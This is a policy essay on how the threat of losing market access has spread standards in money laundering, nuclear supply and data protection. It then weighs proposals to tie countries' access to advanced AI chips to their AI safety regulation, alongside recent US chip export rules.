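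Researchers have disagreed about whether banks punish listed countries. Morse's 2019 study found that foreign banks moved money away from them. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reexamined the data in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* and found that missing values in the control variables had cut the sample from 3,288 observations to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. When they dropped the controls to restore all 47 countries, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect on portfolio investment. Without the controls, their full-sample test could miss a real effect, so it is stronger evidence that the original estimate was fragile than that the true effect is zero.

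A newer Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), supports Morse's conclusion. Lagarda and Verastegui used a statistical procedure to choose the controls from a large set of economic data, and also looked for a sudden change on the date of listing. Banking and capital inflows to listed countries fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, which is $325 million to $650 million a quarter for an economy that produces $100 billion a year. The fall was concentrated in developing and emerging economies. The study also cites work on bank payment messages, which found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments.

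The laws could have spread even if the losses were smaller than this, because governments act on the losses they expect. Local bankers have a strong incentive to tell ministers that a listing will be ruinous. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad pressed for reform.

Lagarda and Verastegui also found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This weakens a listed country's incentive to reform. If listing costs a country 50 and reform recovers half of that, a reform that costs 30 isn't worthwhile financially. The same reform would be worthwhile for a country not yet listed, because it would avoid losing the full 50.

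### Good laws and poor supervision

According to FATF (2022), 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations on money laundering and terrorist financing by 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But it judged only 10 per cent effective at supervising the banks and other businesses concerned. While 52 per cent had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, only 9 per cent applied them effectively. The FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws. Its 2025 review found major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting terrorist financing in nearly 70 per cent of assessed jurisdictions, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

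The gap between law and practice also appears in countries that adopted the rules willingly. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96 per cent of states broadly meet the requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet in field experiments banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. Supervising every bank, estate agent and accountant costs money every year and annoys influential people. In late 2025 the FATF began a new round of assessments that gives more weight to results.

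Nobody has good figures on how much money criminals launder, so the effect on laundering is unknown. Morse found fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks in countries that adopted strong financing laws, but warned that a government worried enough about terrorism to pass such a law is probably taking other steps against it too.

The side effects are easier to see. Some banks stopped serving poor or unstable countries because checking the customers cost more than the business was worth. For a time, Vanuatu and Nauru had no international bank willing to deal with them. The FATF has urged banks to judge risks case by case, but it cannot order them to reopen accounts. A chip maker or cloud company that feared heavy fines might also find it cheaper to leave a small market than to check each buyer.

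### Nuclear supply: inspectors before fuel

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, a member may not sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect how the buyer uses it. The standard is unusually exact. Inspectors account for a country's material in "significant quantities", each the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

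The early rules had a large gap. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully but had not agreed to inspections. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States went further and required most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, including those they had built themselves. The other suppliers adopted this rule only in 1992. Before then, the American law stopped fuel deliveries to India's Tarapur power station, and France supplied the fuel instead.

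This is an example of the outside option, which Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) treats as the main explanation for how far nuclear weapons spread. Buyers could play exporters off against each other while the great powers competed for customers. This became much harder once the exporters agreed on common terms.

South Korea's case shows how strong the pressure could be when suppliers acted together. In the early 1970s it was secretly working towards a nuclear bomb and planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and called the wider alliance into question, and Canada also applied pressure over a reactor sale. South Korea cancelled the French order in January 1976. It stood to lose much more than nuclear technology, because it relied on American troops for its defence.

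Cases like this rarely appear in a count of sanctions, because the threat was enough. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), studied a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He concluded that American sanctions had been poor at stopping weapons programmes already under way, but that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, they had deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. The governments that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, which is why the sanctions imposed so often failed. Deterrence is a less convincing explanation for why suspensions of American tariff preferences were also rare, because many severe violators were still openly breaking the rules.

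Other research is less favourable to the bargain. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving this aid were more likely to start a weapons programme, particularly if they faced a military threat. Civilian aid trains scientists and builds facilities that a government can later use for weapons. Countries already interested in a bomb may have sought out more aid. The concern still applies to AI, because chips offered as a reward for safety rules would also increase a country's capacity to build dangerous systems.

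Inspections did not always uncover what countries were hiding. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting. They had missed it because they verified only what Iraq declared. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. Pakistan avoided much of the system by using stolen centrifuge designs and buying parts from European companies.

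Suppliers have also waived the condition for friendly countries. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the rule requiring full inspections, although India had kept its nuclear weapons and still had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Personal data: what Japan and South Korea changed

EU law limits when companies can send personal data to countries that might not protect it. If the European Commission finds a country's protection "adequate", data can flow there as freely as within the EU. The EU's highest court has interpreted "adequate" to mean "essentially equivalent" to European protection. The Commission looks at the country's laws, whether an independent regulator enforces them, and when police and intelligence services can see the data. It consults European data regulators and the member states before deciding, and reviews its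 decisions at least every four years.

Companies can still send data to a country that fails the assessment if they use standard contracts, but they have to check the risks themselves and can face large fines. Meta was fined €1.2 billion in 2023 over transfers to the United States. The penalty for a country's weak laws thus falls first on the companies that deal with it, much as in banking.

Japan won EU approval in January 2019. It had rewritten its privacy law in 2015 and moved supervision from several ministries to one independent commission. The EU still found gaps, so the Japanese commission issued binding Supplementary Rules. These treated information about sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive, and gave people rights over data that a company planned to delete within six months, which Japanese law had excluded. Japan also set up a way for Europeans to complain about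 Japanese authorities' access to their data.

The Supplementary Rules covered only data from Europe, so for a while a Japanese company had to protect data from a customer in Paris more strictly than data from a customer in Osaka. Japan later removed the six-month exception for everyone in a reform that took effect in 2022, so at least one foreign demand spread into domestic law. A condition on AI chips could have the same narrow reach if a government applied safety rules only in the data centres that house imported chips.

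South Korea had to make a bigger institutional change. Its talks with the EU stalled because the privacy commission had too few powers and too little independence. In 2020 parliament made the commission a central government agency and transferred other bodies' enforcement powers to it. The EU approved the country in December 2021. Nine months later the commission fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won, or $70 million, for using people's online activity in advertising without proper consent. That is good evidence that the new powers were real. Japan's commission has relied much more on guidance and advice.

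The EU deserves only part of the credit for these reforms. Japan was also reacting to a huge leak of customer records in 2014, and South Korean businesses wanted clearer rules on the use of data. Still, the timing and content of Japan's Supplementary Rules and South Korea's transfer of powers closely match the EU's demands. The reforms' effect on privacy is much less certain. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023) finds more digital trade after approval, but that measures the value of access rather than any change in privacy.

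The Commission was strict with smaller partners but willing to overlook the shortcomings of a powerful one, the United States. It approved two successive data-transfer arrangements for American companies, and the EU's court struck down both, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had brought the challenges, so the correction came from an independent court that private citizens could reach.

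### Five features, and how AI compares

The regimes differ in ways that probably affect how well they work. The last column describes AI as it stands in late 2026.

| | Aviation | Money laundering | Nuclear supply | Personal data | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed technical standard | Yes | Yes, but clearer for laws than for results | Yes | EU standard, which others have partly copied | No |
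| Independent assessor | Partly: ICAO audits, but the US regulator decides on US access | Partly: other governments do much of the assessing | Yes | Partly: the EU decides, under court review | No |
| Few alternative suppliers | Partly | Yes, for international banking | Yes, when exporters cooperate | Partly: contracts offer another route | Yes for the best chips, less so for models |
| Private firms apply the penalty | Little | Yes | Little | Yes | Partly |
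| Sponsor obeys the standard | Yes, on the whole | In law more than in practice | No, for the five recognised nuclear powers | Mostly | Only in part |

Counting how many of these features a regime has would be a poor way to predict its success. Money laundering rules have most of them, and they produced nearly universal laws but very uneven supervision. The nuclear regime exempts its most powerful sponsors and gives private firms little part in enforcement, yet it probably helped deter several countries from seeking a bomb. With only four cases, all of them regimes that lasted, we can't tell how much each feature contributes. The comparison does suggest that fear of losing access gets a government to act, and that what it does depends on what the assessor checks. Aviation assessors, for example, ask for trained inspectors and evidence of their work, so countries that want to pass have to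 hire inspectors.

AI has no common standard for judging national regulators, although the EU imposes legal duties on the developers of the most capable models and companies have published their own safety frameworks. Inspectors can count plutonium, but experts do not agree on which tests would show that an advanced model is safe enough to release, and a test can go out of date within months. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) base their proposal partly on the aviation and money laundering regimes, and accept that governments would first have to agree on minimum standards. Governments could start with things that are easier to check, such as whether a regulator has the legal power to demand test results and enough technical staff to read them.

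No international body assesses countries' AI oversight. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere test individual models, which is like inspecting individual aircraft. Judging whether another country's regulator does its job requires different methods, and the FATF and ICAO took years to develop theirs.

Conditions on access have an advantage in AI because supply is more concentrated than it is for nuclear goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A country that wants large numbers of the most advanced chips therefore has few other places to get them, but one that mainly wants to use AI can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters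 are public, and run it on older or smuggled hardware.

Private companies already do some enforcement. Chip makers need export licences for many sales, and some cloud companies check who their customers are. These measures are meant to keep computing power away from barred users. A bank avoids a grey-listed country because its own regulator may fine it for a bad customer, whereas a chip seller faces no similar fine for supplying a country that leaves its AI developers unsupervised. Governments could introduce one, but sellers would then need a list as clear as the FATF's, and the standard and assessor needed to produce it are missing.

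The hardest feature to reproduce for AI may be a sponsor that follows the rules it asks of others. In aviation, the United States submits to ICAO audits, although the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 exposed serious failings in its oversight. On AI, California has passed safety rules for the largest developers, but Congress has not enacted a general duty to test advanced models before release. A government that the United States asked to set up an AI regulator could reasonably expect the United States to set one up first. The EU has gone further in its law but has less to withhold. It makes none of the leading AI chips, though a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

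## How would access to AI be tied to safety rules?

Several researchers have designed schemes that would give AI the standard and the assessor it lacks. Under three of them, none of which exists yet, a country's access to AI goods or advanced chips would depend on how well it regulates AI companies. Two other proposals would attach the condition to the chip itself and require much less of the country that buys it.

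The easiest conditions to check are mostly about where chips are and who rents them. Duties more directly related to safety, such as testing a model properly before release, are harder for an outsider to verify.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, an approach called jurisdictional certification. It would develop minimum standards with national regulators and industry, then check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. A country would lose its certificate if it stopped complying.

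Their sample standard would make each country license three things:

- **Large models.** Before training a model with more than 10^24 calculations, a company would tell the regulator about its data, hardware and methods, and someone would assess the risks.
- **Companies that train such models.** A licence would depend on good security and a record of following the rules.
- **Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.** Operators would account for every chip, protect the models they host, report customers who train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and turn away unlicensed developers.

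The numbers were only examples, and the first is now out of date. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times that many calculations.

Countries might also have to adopt the trade restrictions to be certified. Normally, each government would prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. That should raise p, the chance of punishment. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left, other members might stop enforcing the rules too. The organization would therefore face pressure to certify its biggest members whatever they did, as the European Commission was lenient towards the United States on data protection.

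Small states could ask the organization to monitor companies for them, while keeping the power to impose penalties. This would help governments that are willing to comply but have no technical staff. But the organization would then be partly evaluating its own work.

One practical problem with the import ban is that few companies know where all the AI in their products comes from. A carmaker might buy design software from a firm that rents a model from a third company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes earlier research on this "accountability horizon", which found that companies can see little of the supply chain beyond the firms they contract with. Trager and colleagues point out that timber certifiers already track wood through every owner and that developers can mark digital files to show their origin, but they accept that controls on software need further work. A mark on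 a file would not show which model helped design a car, so the ban seems most workable for AI services that a foreign company sells directly.

Bargaining could also take years. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organization's structure within six months of a summit, and noted that 52 governments had negotiated the main aviation treaty in about a month in 1944. Three years after their proposal, no such organization exists. As a fallback, they suggested that a small group of countries start the organization and admit others later. This would be quicker, but the countries left out would have less reason to see the standards as legitimate.

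### Would an import ban be legal?

WTO rules generally prohibit governments from restricting imports through quotas or licences. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) gives the example of India, which lost a case because it had required carmakers to balance certain imports with exports. A ban on goods from uncertified countries would therefore need an exception.

Trager and colleagues think a government could defend a trade ban under two exceptions to WTO rules, one for measures that protect life or health and one for essential security interests. To use the life or health exception, the government may have to show that its ban is necessary. WTO judges would weigh how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect a ban based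 on agreed international standards to pass this test, provided that it reduces the risks.

Governments would not have to wait for all scientists to agree about those risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites an asbestos dispute in which the WTO's Appellate Body allowed a government to rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion.

The legal case for banning imports is stronger for a dangerous AI model than for ordinary goods made with AI. A shirt designed with an uncertified model does not endanger its wearer, and Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions "arguably" extend to how a product was made. A careful company in a badly regulated country could also argue that the importing country should have tested the company's model instead of banning all of its country's products. If importers cannot trace the AI used in a product, the ban does little to achieve its aim.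 The security exception gives governments more discretion, but it suits controls on advanced chips better than a ban on shirts.

### Chips in return for regulation

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes using export controls instead. The United States and its allies would form the core of a group whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other members, and keeping countries outside the group from acquiring or building high-risk systems, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

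Members would negotiate the safety standards through an international organization and write them into their own laws. The organization's experts and other members would check compliance, and powerful members could contribute information from their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe does not explain how an expelled country could return.

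The shared benefits are meant to compensate countries for the cost of regulation. They could include subsidised use of AI models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country might collect these benefits and then leave. In the compliance formula, p(V − A) > C, anything the country keeps after expulsion adds equally to V, the value of access, and A, its outside option, so downloaded model weights give it no reason to keep complying. A subscription does, because the supplier can cancel it, but that will also make many governments wary of depending on a foreign supplier.

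*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a student commentary on the plan in JOLT Digest, asks what the United States would gain by sharing its most advanced technology. O'Keefe answers that shared prosperity would give countries an alternative to Chinese offers, and that common rules would discourage governments from weakening safety laws to compete for investment.

The commentary also points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. O'Keefe's plan would require members to regulate their own companies. This addresses the charge of hypocrisy, but the plan has to wait for Congress to legislate. O'Keefe concedes that even governments with AI laws may be lenient towards their own leading companies.

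### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan is modelled on the nuclear regime. An international agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor compliance. Countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that met the safeguards. If an excluded country came back into compliance, the members could reassess it.

The penalty would grow over time. A country that lost access could keep using the chips it already had, but new generations arrive so quickly that its chips would fall behind within a few years. Belfield expects stockpiling to help little for the same reason.

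The plan would begin with a register of advanced chips, which could rely on reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second phase would add random audits, and the third would add security features built into the chips. A country's access would depend on its safety regulation only in the fourth and last phase. The first three phases mainly help enforce rules against diverting chips, and governments that cared only about diversion could stop after the third.

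Any restriction also encourages smuggling. Belfield replied in 2024 that existing controls already created this incentive and that most assessments found little diversion. The claim about diversion is now harder to defend. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $25,000 each, that is some 6,400 chips, enough for six data centres at Trager and colleagues' threshold.

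Belfield expects countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent losing access because they lack an approved regulator. The scheme could also look like the nuclear treaty, under which only some countries are allowed to have a dangerous technology. Winter-Levy reports that supporters of wider chip sales have a related worry that the Emirates and India might stop cooperating on AI safety altogether if the United States restricted their access.

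Belfield replies that American chip controls already exist and will probably stay, so a published route to access is better than a ban without one. This argument is persuasive for countries that already face restrictions, but for a country that can buy chips freely, the agreement would only take away that freedom.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a much stricter draft treaty, uses the same leverage. Members would stop creating more capable general-purpose AI and would deny chips to countries that did not join. Joining would be an enormous sacrifice for a country with leading AI companies, and a much smaller one for a country that only uses AI.

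### Putting the condition in the chip

Export controls rely on officials being able to find out where a chip goes after its sale and what its owner does with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to do either. Chips could supply some of this information. A trusted server can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals take longer to travel farther, so a late reply may show that someone has moved the chip. In April 2026 Chatham House described a bill then before Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would require companies to verify their chips' location.

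Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposes higher import limits for chips with such features in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The plan builds on the AI diffusion rule, since withdrawn, which let each company in a middle group of countries import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Burga would cut the limit to 200 in the less trusted of these countries, including India and Indonesia, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

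The American export control agency would issue the certificates. A chipmaker would have to show that its chip was difficult to tamper with and either reported its location or became much less useful for barred activities. If people found a way around the protections, the agency could revoke the certificate for that model of chip.

This condition would do little to spread AI safety rules. A company could import 1,700 certified chips into a country with no AI regulator, while a company in a country with an excellent regulator could import only 200 ordinary ones. The location check would still be useful against smuggling. Burga notes that if an owner took a chip offline, the missing reports would alert officials to a possible problem.

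Gomes's proposal comes closer to a safety rule. Chipmakers would face lighter export restrictions if their products had certified safeguards. Chips would keep a signed log of every large training run and would have to check in periodically with an oversight body. The most capable models would run only on approved machines. A chip that missed a check-in could do less but would not shut down immediately. A country or company that kept breaking the rules would face closer monitoring, then a suspended certificate, and eventually referral to an international body and possible export controls.

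A log records how much computing power a developer used but not whether the resulting model is safe. Small changes that greatly affect safety would not show up in it either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed an older model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20.

Buyers may also refuse chips that a foreign government could disable or use to spy on them. Gomes would require several parties to approve any restriction, record every decision in a log open to independent audit, and have regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN verify compliance. Some buyers might welcome the checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that companies in countries Washington distrusts could use them to prove they were following their licence terms.

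The stronger safeguards need more development. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), no existing standard for tamper protection is suited to AI chips. Older chips without the new features will also stay in use for years.

### What countries would have to do

Most of the concrete duties come from Trager and colleagues and from Belfield, who would have national AI safety institutes test models and would eventually let regulators block a release. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds cross-border reporting on high-risk models and compares this to the treaty requiring governments to give urgent notice of a nuclear accident.

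The table shows how far an outside assessor could verify each duty.

| Duty | Verifiable? | What an outsider could see, and what might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator or safety institute with legal powers and staff | Yes | Laws, budgets and staff numbers are visible; the quality of the work is less so |
| A register of advanced chips | Mostly | Auditors can compare sales records with chips on site; smuggled chips would be missing |
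| Customer checks at data centres | Partly | Auditors can read the records; a front company may still pass the check |
| Security for model weights | Partly | Inspectors can test the defences; nobody may notice a successful theft |
| Notice and risk assessment before a large training run | Partly | Chip-use records may expose an undeclared run; a superficial assessment is harder to spot |
| Independent tests before release | Partly | An assessor can repeat some tests; experts disagree about which results are good enough |
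| Incident reporting | Law only | Few reports could mean few incidents or a lot of silence |

The register is the easiest of the technical measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high and estimates that it would take less than a year. Inspecting developers is harder because they can quickly change or hide software, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns.

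An assessor could still look for signs that a regulator does its job. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades the regulation of AI agents in tiers. A policy specific to agents is enough for the third tier, but the top two also require evidence of regulatory action. A certifier could similarly ask for evidence such as inspection reports, fines or releases that the regulator had delayed. Otherwise, countries would probably pass good laws and barely enforce them, as many did under the money laundering rules.

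### A country with data centres but no frontier model

A mid-sized country might have several large data centres that rent out imported chips, mostly to foreign companies, but no frontier AI developers of its own. Requiring this country to license frontier developers would take almost no effort and make little difference to safety. The duties on data centres would matter much more, because a customer could rent chips for a dangerous training run, or a thief could copy a model stored there.

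An import ban might hardly affect this country. In one version of Trager and colleagues' rule, the ban depends on where a company trained the AI, so local firms that used models from certified countries could keep exporting. Losing access to new chips is the more serious threat.

Suppose access to new chips is worth 100 a year to the country (V). If it lost access, the chips it already had would still earn money, so its outside option (A) might be worth 80 in the first year. As those chips aged, A might fall to 40 by the fifth year. The gap V − A would then grow from 20 to 60.

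Suppose also that the data-centre duties cost 8 a year and that a breach has a 60 per cent chance of being punished. Running a competent regulator costs 10, but failing to do so has only a 20 per cent chance of being punished, because poor supervision is hard to prove. All these numbers are invented.

| | Cost (C) | p | p(V − A), first year | p(V − A), fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and customer checks | 8 | 0.6 | 12 | 36 |
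| Competent regulator | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 12 |

In the first year, the government benefits most from keeping the register and checking customers but neglecting the regulator. By the fifth year, a competent regulator is only just worth its cost. A government that looked that far ahead might start building one immediately, but one facing an election in two years might not.

Mistakes by the assessor could easily remove this incentive. If the assessor wrongly failed one compliant country in ten, a compliant country's chance of getting access, q, would be 0.9. For the regulator in the fifth year, the expanded formula then gives (p + q − 1)(V − A) = (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) × 60 = 6, which is less than the cost of 10. The duties that are hardest to measure are therefore hard to enforce for two reasons: the assessor misses breaches and also denies access to countries that have complied.

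Trager and colleagues' monitoring service could help with cost and measurement. Suppose international inspectors did half the regulator's work, cutting the regulator's cost to 5, and their presence raised the chance of punishment to 40 per cent. Even in the first year, with the same rate of mistakes, the left side would be (0.4 + 0.9 − 1) × 20 = 6. This is more than the cost of 5, so the government would have a reason to supervise its data centres properly.

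## What have countries changed to get American AI chips?

The United States was already attaching conditions to its AI chips while researchers were designing these schemes. In 2023 it extended its licence requirements beyond China to several other countries, and some foreign governments and companies have since made changes to win or keep access. The Emirati technology company G42 removed Huawei equipment, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States, and Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chips leaving the country.

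These changes brought the United States money or diplomatic gains, or helped keep chips from China. None of the three countries' reported terms included a law requiring developers to test AI models, report incidents or answer to an AI regulator. Some other government may have passed an AI safety rule to help it get chips, but the American rules have given governments little reason to do so.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

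The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes how the rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo still could not buy them. Each country in the middle group, which included most of the world, could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, and an agreement between its government and Washington could double that number.

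The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, would have run the system. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards.

Companies had a separate way to get more chips. A company based in a middle-group country, such as G42, could apply for trusted status so that its chips would not count towards the national cap. To qualify, it had to make verifiable commitments on physical and computer security and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for instance through large-scale surveillance. The big American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and put no more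 than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country.

The security commitments were mainly rules against diverting chips, and the limits on where cloud companies put their chips served American economic and strategic interests. The human rights promise resembles the older conditions on tariff preferences, except that a company made it instead of a government.

The rule came closest to AI safety in its treatment of model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 calculations, to many countries. No model had reached that threshold at the time. After a year, companies would also have had to meet security standards wherever they stored the weights of powerful models. A thief could do serious harm with such a model, so this was partly a safety rule. But BIS would have imposed it directly on companies, so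 the host country would not have needed to pass a law or hire an inspector. Nobody would have had to test a model before releasing it. Open-weight models were exempt.

The quality of a country's AI regulation also did not decide which group it joined. A later Carnegie Endowment analysis pointed out that Poland was not on the list of favoured partners. The Netherlands was, although the same EU law on AI applies in both countries. The rule also did not mention any way for a country to move up to the favoured group. A middle-group government that agreed to everything Washington asked could expect only a doubled cap.

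The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The formal repeal came eighteen months later, and until then companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

So the rule never showed whether governments would make reforms in exchange for another 50,000 chips. It may still have made later American promises less believable, because a government that had spent early 2025 preparing an offer to raise its cap would have seen the cap scrapped.

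### A draft that asked for investment

By March 2026 the administration was considering a replacement. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, described a draft whose conditions became stricter as the number of chips increased:

| Number of chips | Condition in the draft | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Possibly a licence, unless the seller monitors the chips and the buyer's software stops them from joining a larger cluster | Diversion |
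| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government | Depends on the assurances |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export control officials | Diversion |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees | Commercial, or diversion |

Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the draft did not exempt close allies. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the draft could help keep chips from reaching China, but he thought such broad licensing raised concerns that the government wanted bargaining power over its allies more than security. The software requirement might have had some safety value, since training a frontier model takes many linked chips, but it applied only to small installations. The draft did not cover model weights.

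The rule that BIS issued eight months later was much narrower. Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes no investment requirement and no general demand for government assurances. The rule's new country licences apply to five countries, not the whole world. Officials could still ask for investment in private when deciding on a large licence application.

### Licences for five more countries

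The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It also covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged the five countries to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted.

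The rule also gives American companies an advantage. A qualifying buyer with its headquarters or parent company in the United States does not need one of the new country licences if the seller reports the transaction. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company, which needs a licence however well Malaysia's government supervises AI.

The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 that controls on one set of countries would push smuggling into others, perhaps in Latin America. Brazil's place on the list fits that prediction. If smugglers keep moving, officials will have to keep adding countries to the list, regardless of those countries' AI laws.

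Singapore objected more to being under suspicion than to the rule's aim. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. The government was discussing the details of the rule with American officials.

### G42 and the Gulf governments

G42 is the clearest example of a change that followed an American demand. When the United States began requiring licences for chip sales to the Emirates in 2023, its officials worried that Chinese institutions were using chips in foreign data centres or buying them through shell companies. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei technology and formed a partnership with Microsoft. In exchange, it got access to Nvidia chips.

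The condition was probably the main reason G42 removed working equipment, since doing so is expensive and the company's licences were at stake at the time, though G42 may have wanted to work with Microsoft anyway. The change was mainly diplomatic, because it drew an important Emirati company away from China, but it also reduced the risk of diversion.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Microsoft and the Biden administration also credited the deal with encouraging the Emirates to adopt security measures and other practices needed for responsible AI development, under Microsoft's supervision. These terms came closer to addressing AI safety than any others in the Gulf. However, the commitments were made through a business deal, so they would not bind an Emirati company that had no such deal. Microsoft was also supervising its own partner, whereas a regulator should have no commercial interest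 in the company it inspects.

American officials tried and failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Licensing delays frustrated both Microsoft and the Emiratis. The Diffusion Rule was partly an attempt to replace such case-by-case bargaining with standard terms.

The Trump administration returned to individual deals but asked for different things. The Commerce Department said in March 2026 that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had both agreed to invest in the United States as part of deals for American chips. Saudi Arabia also had to provide government assurances before buying advanced chips, according to the draft that Reuters saw. The investments are commercial terms, and like the assurances, they are government promises rather than changes to law. Promises to invest can also be hard to check, since the money may arrive over many years and some of it might have gone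 to American companies without any deal.

The Commerce Department called these agreements historic and was considering making the approach official. Governments hoping for chips could reasonably conclude that offering investment would help them more than creating an AI regulator.

### Malaysia's export permit

Malaysia changed its export rules for American AI chips, and the order of events suggests that American pressure was the reason. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force to tighten the regulations. On 4 July, Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) announced that exports of high-performance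 American AI chips would need a permit, with immediate effect. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) adds that the requirement covers chips passing through the country.

The ministry said it was closing gaps in its regulations. It had been planning to tighten them since March, so the leaked draft may have affected only the timing. Either way, Washington's first request came before the reform.

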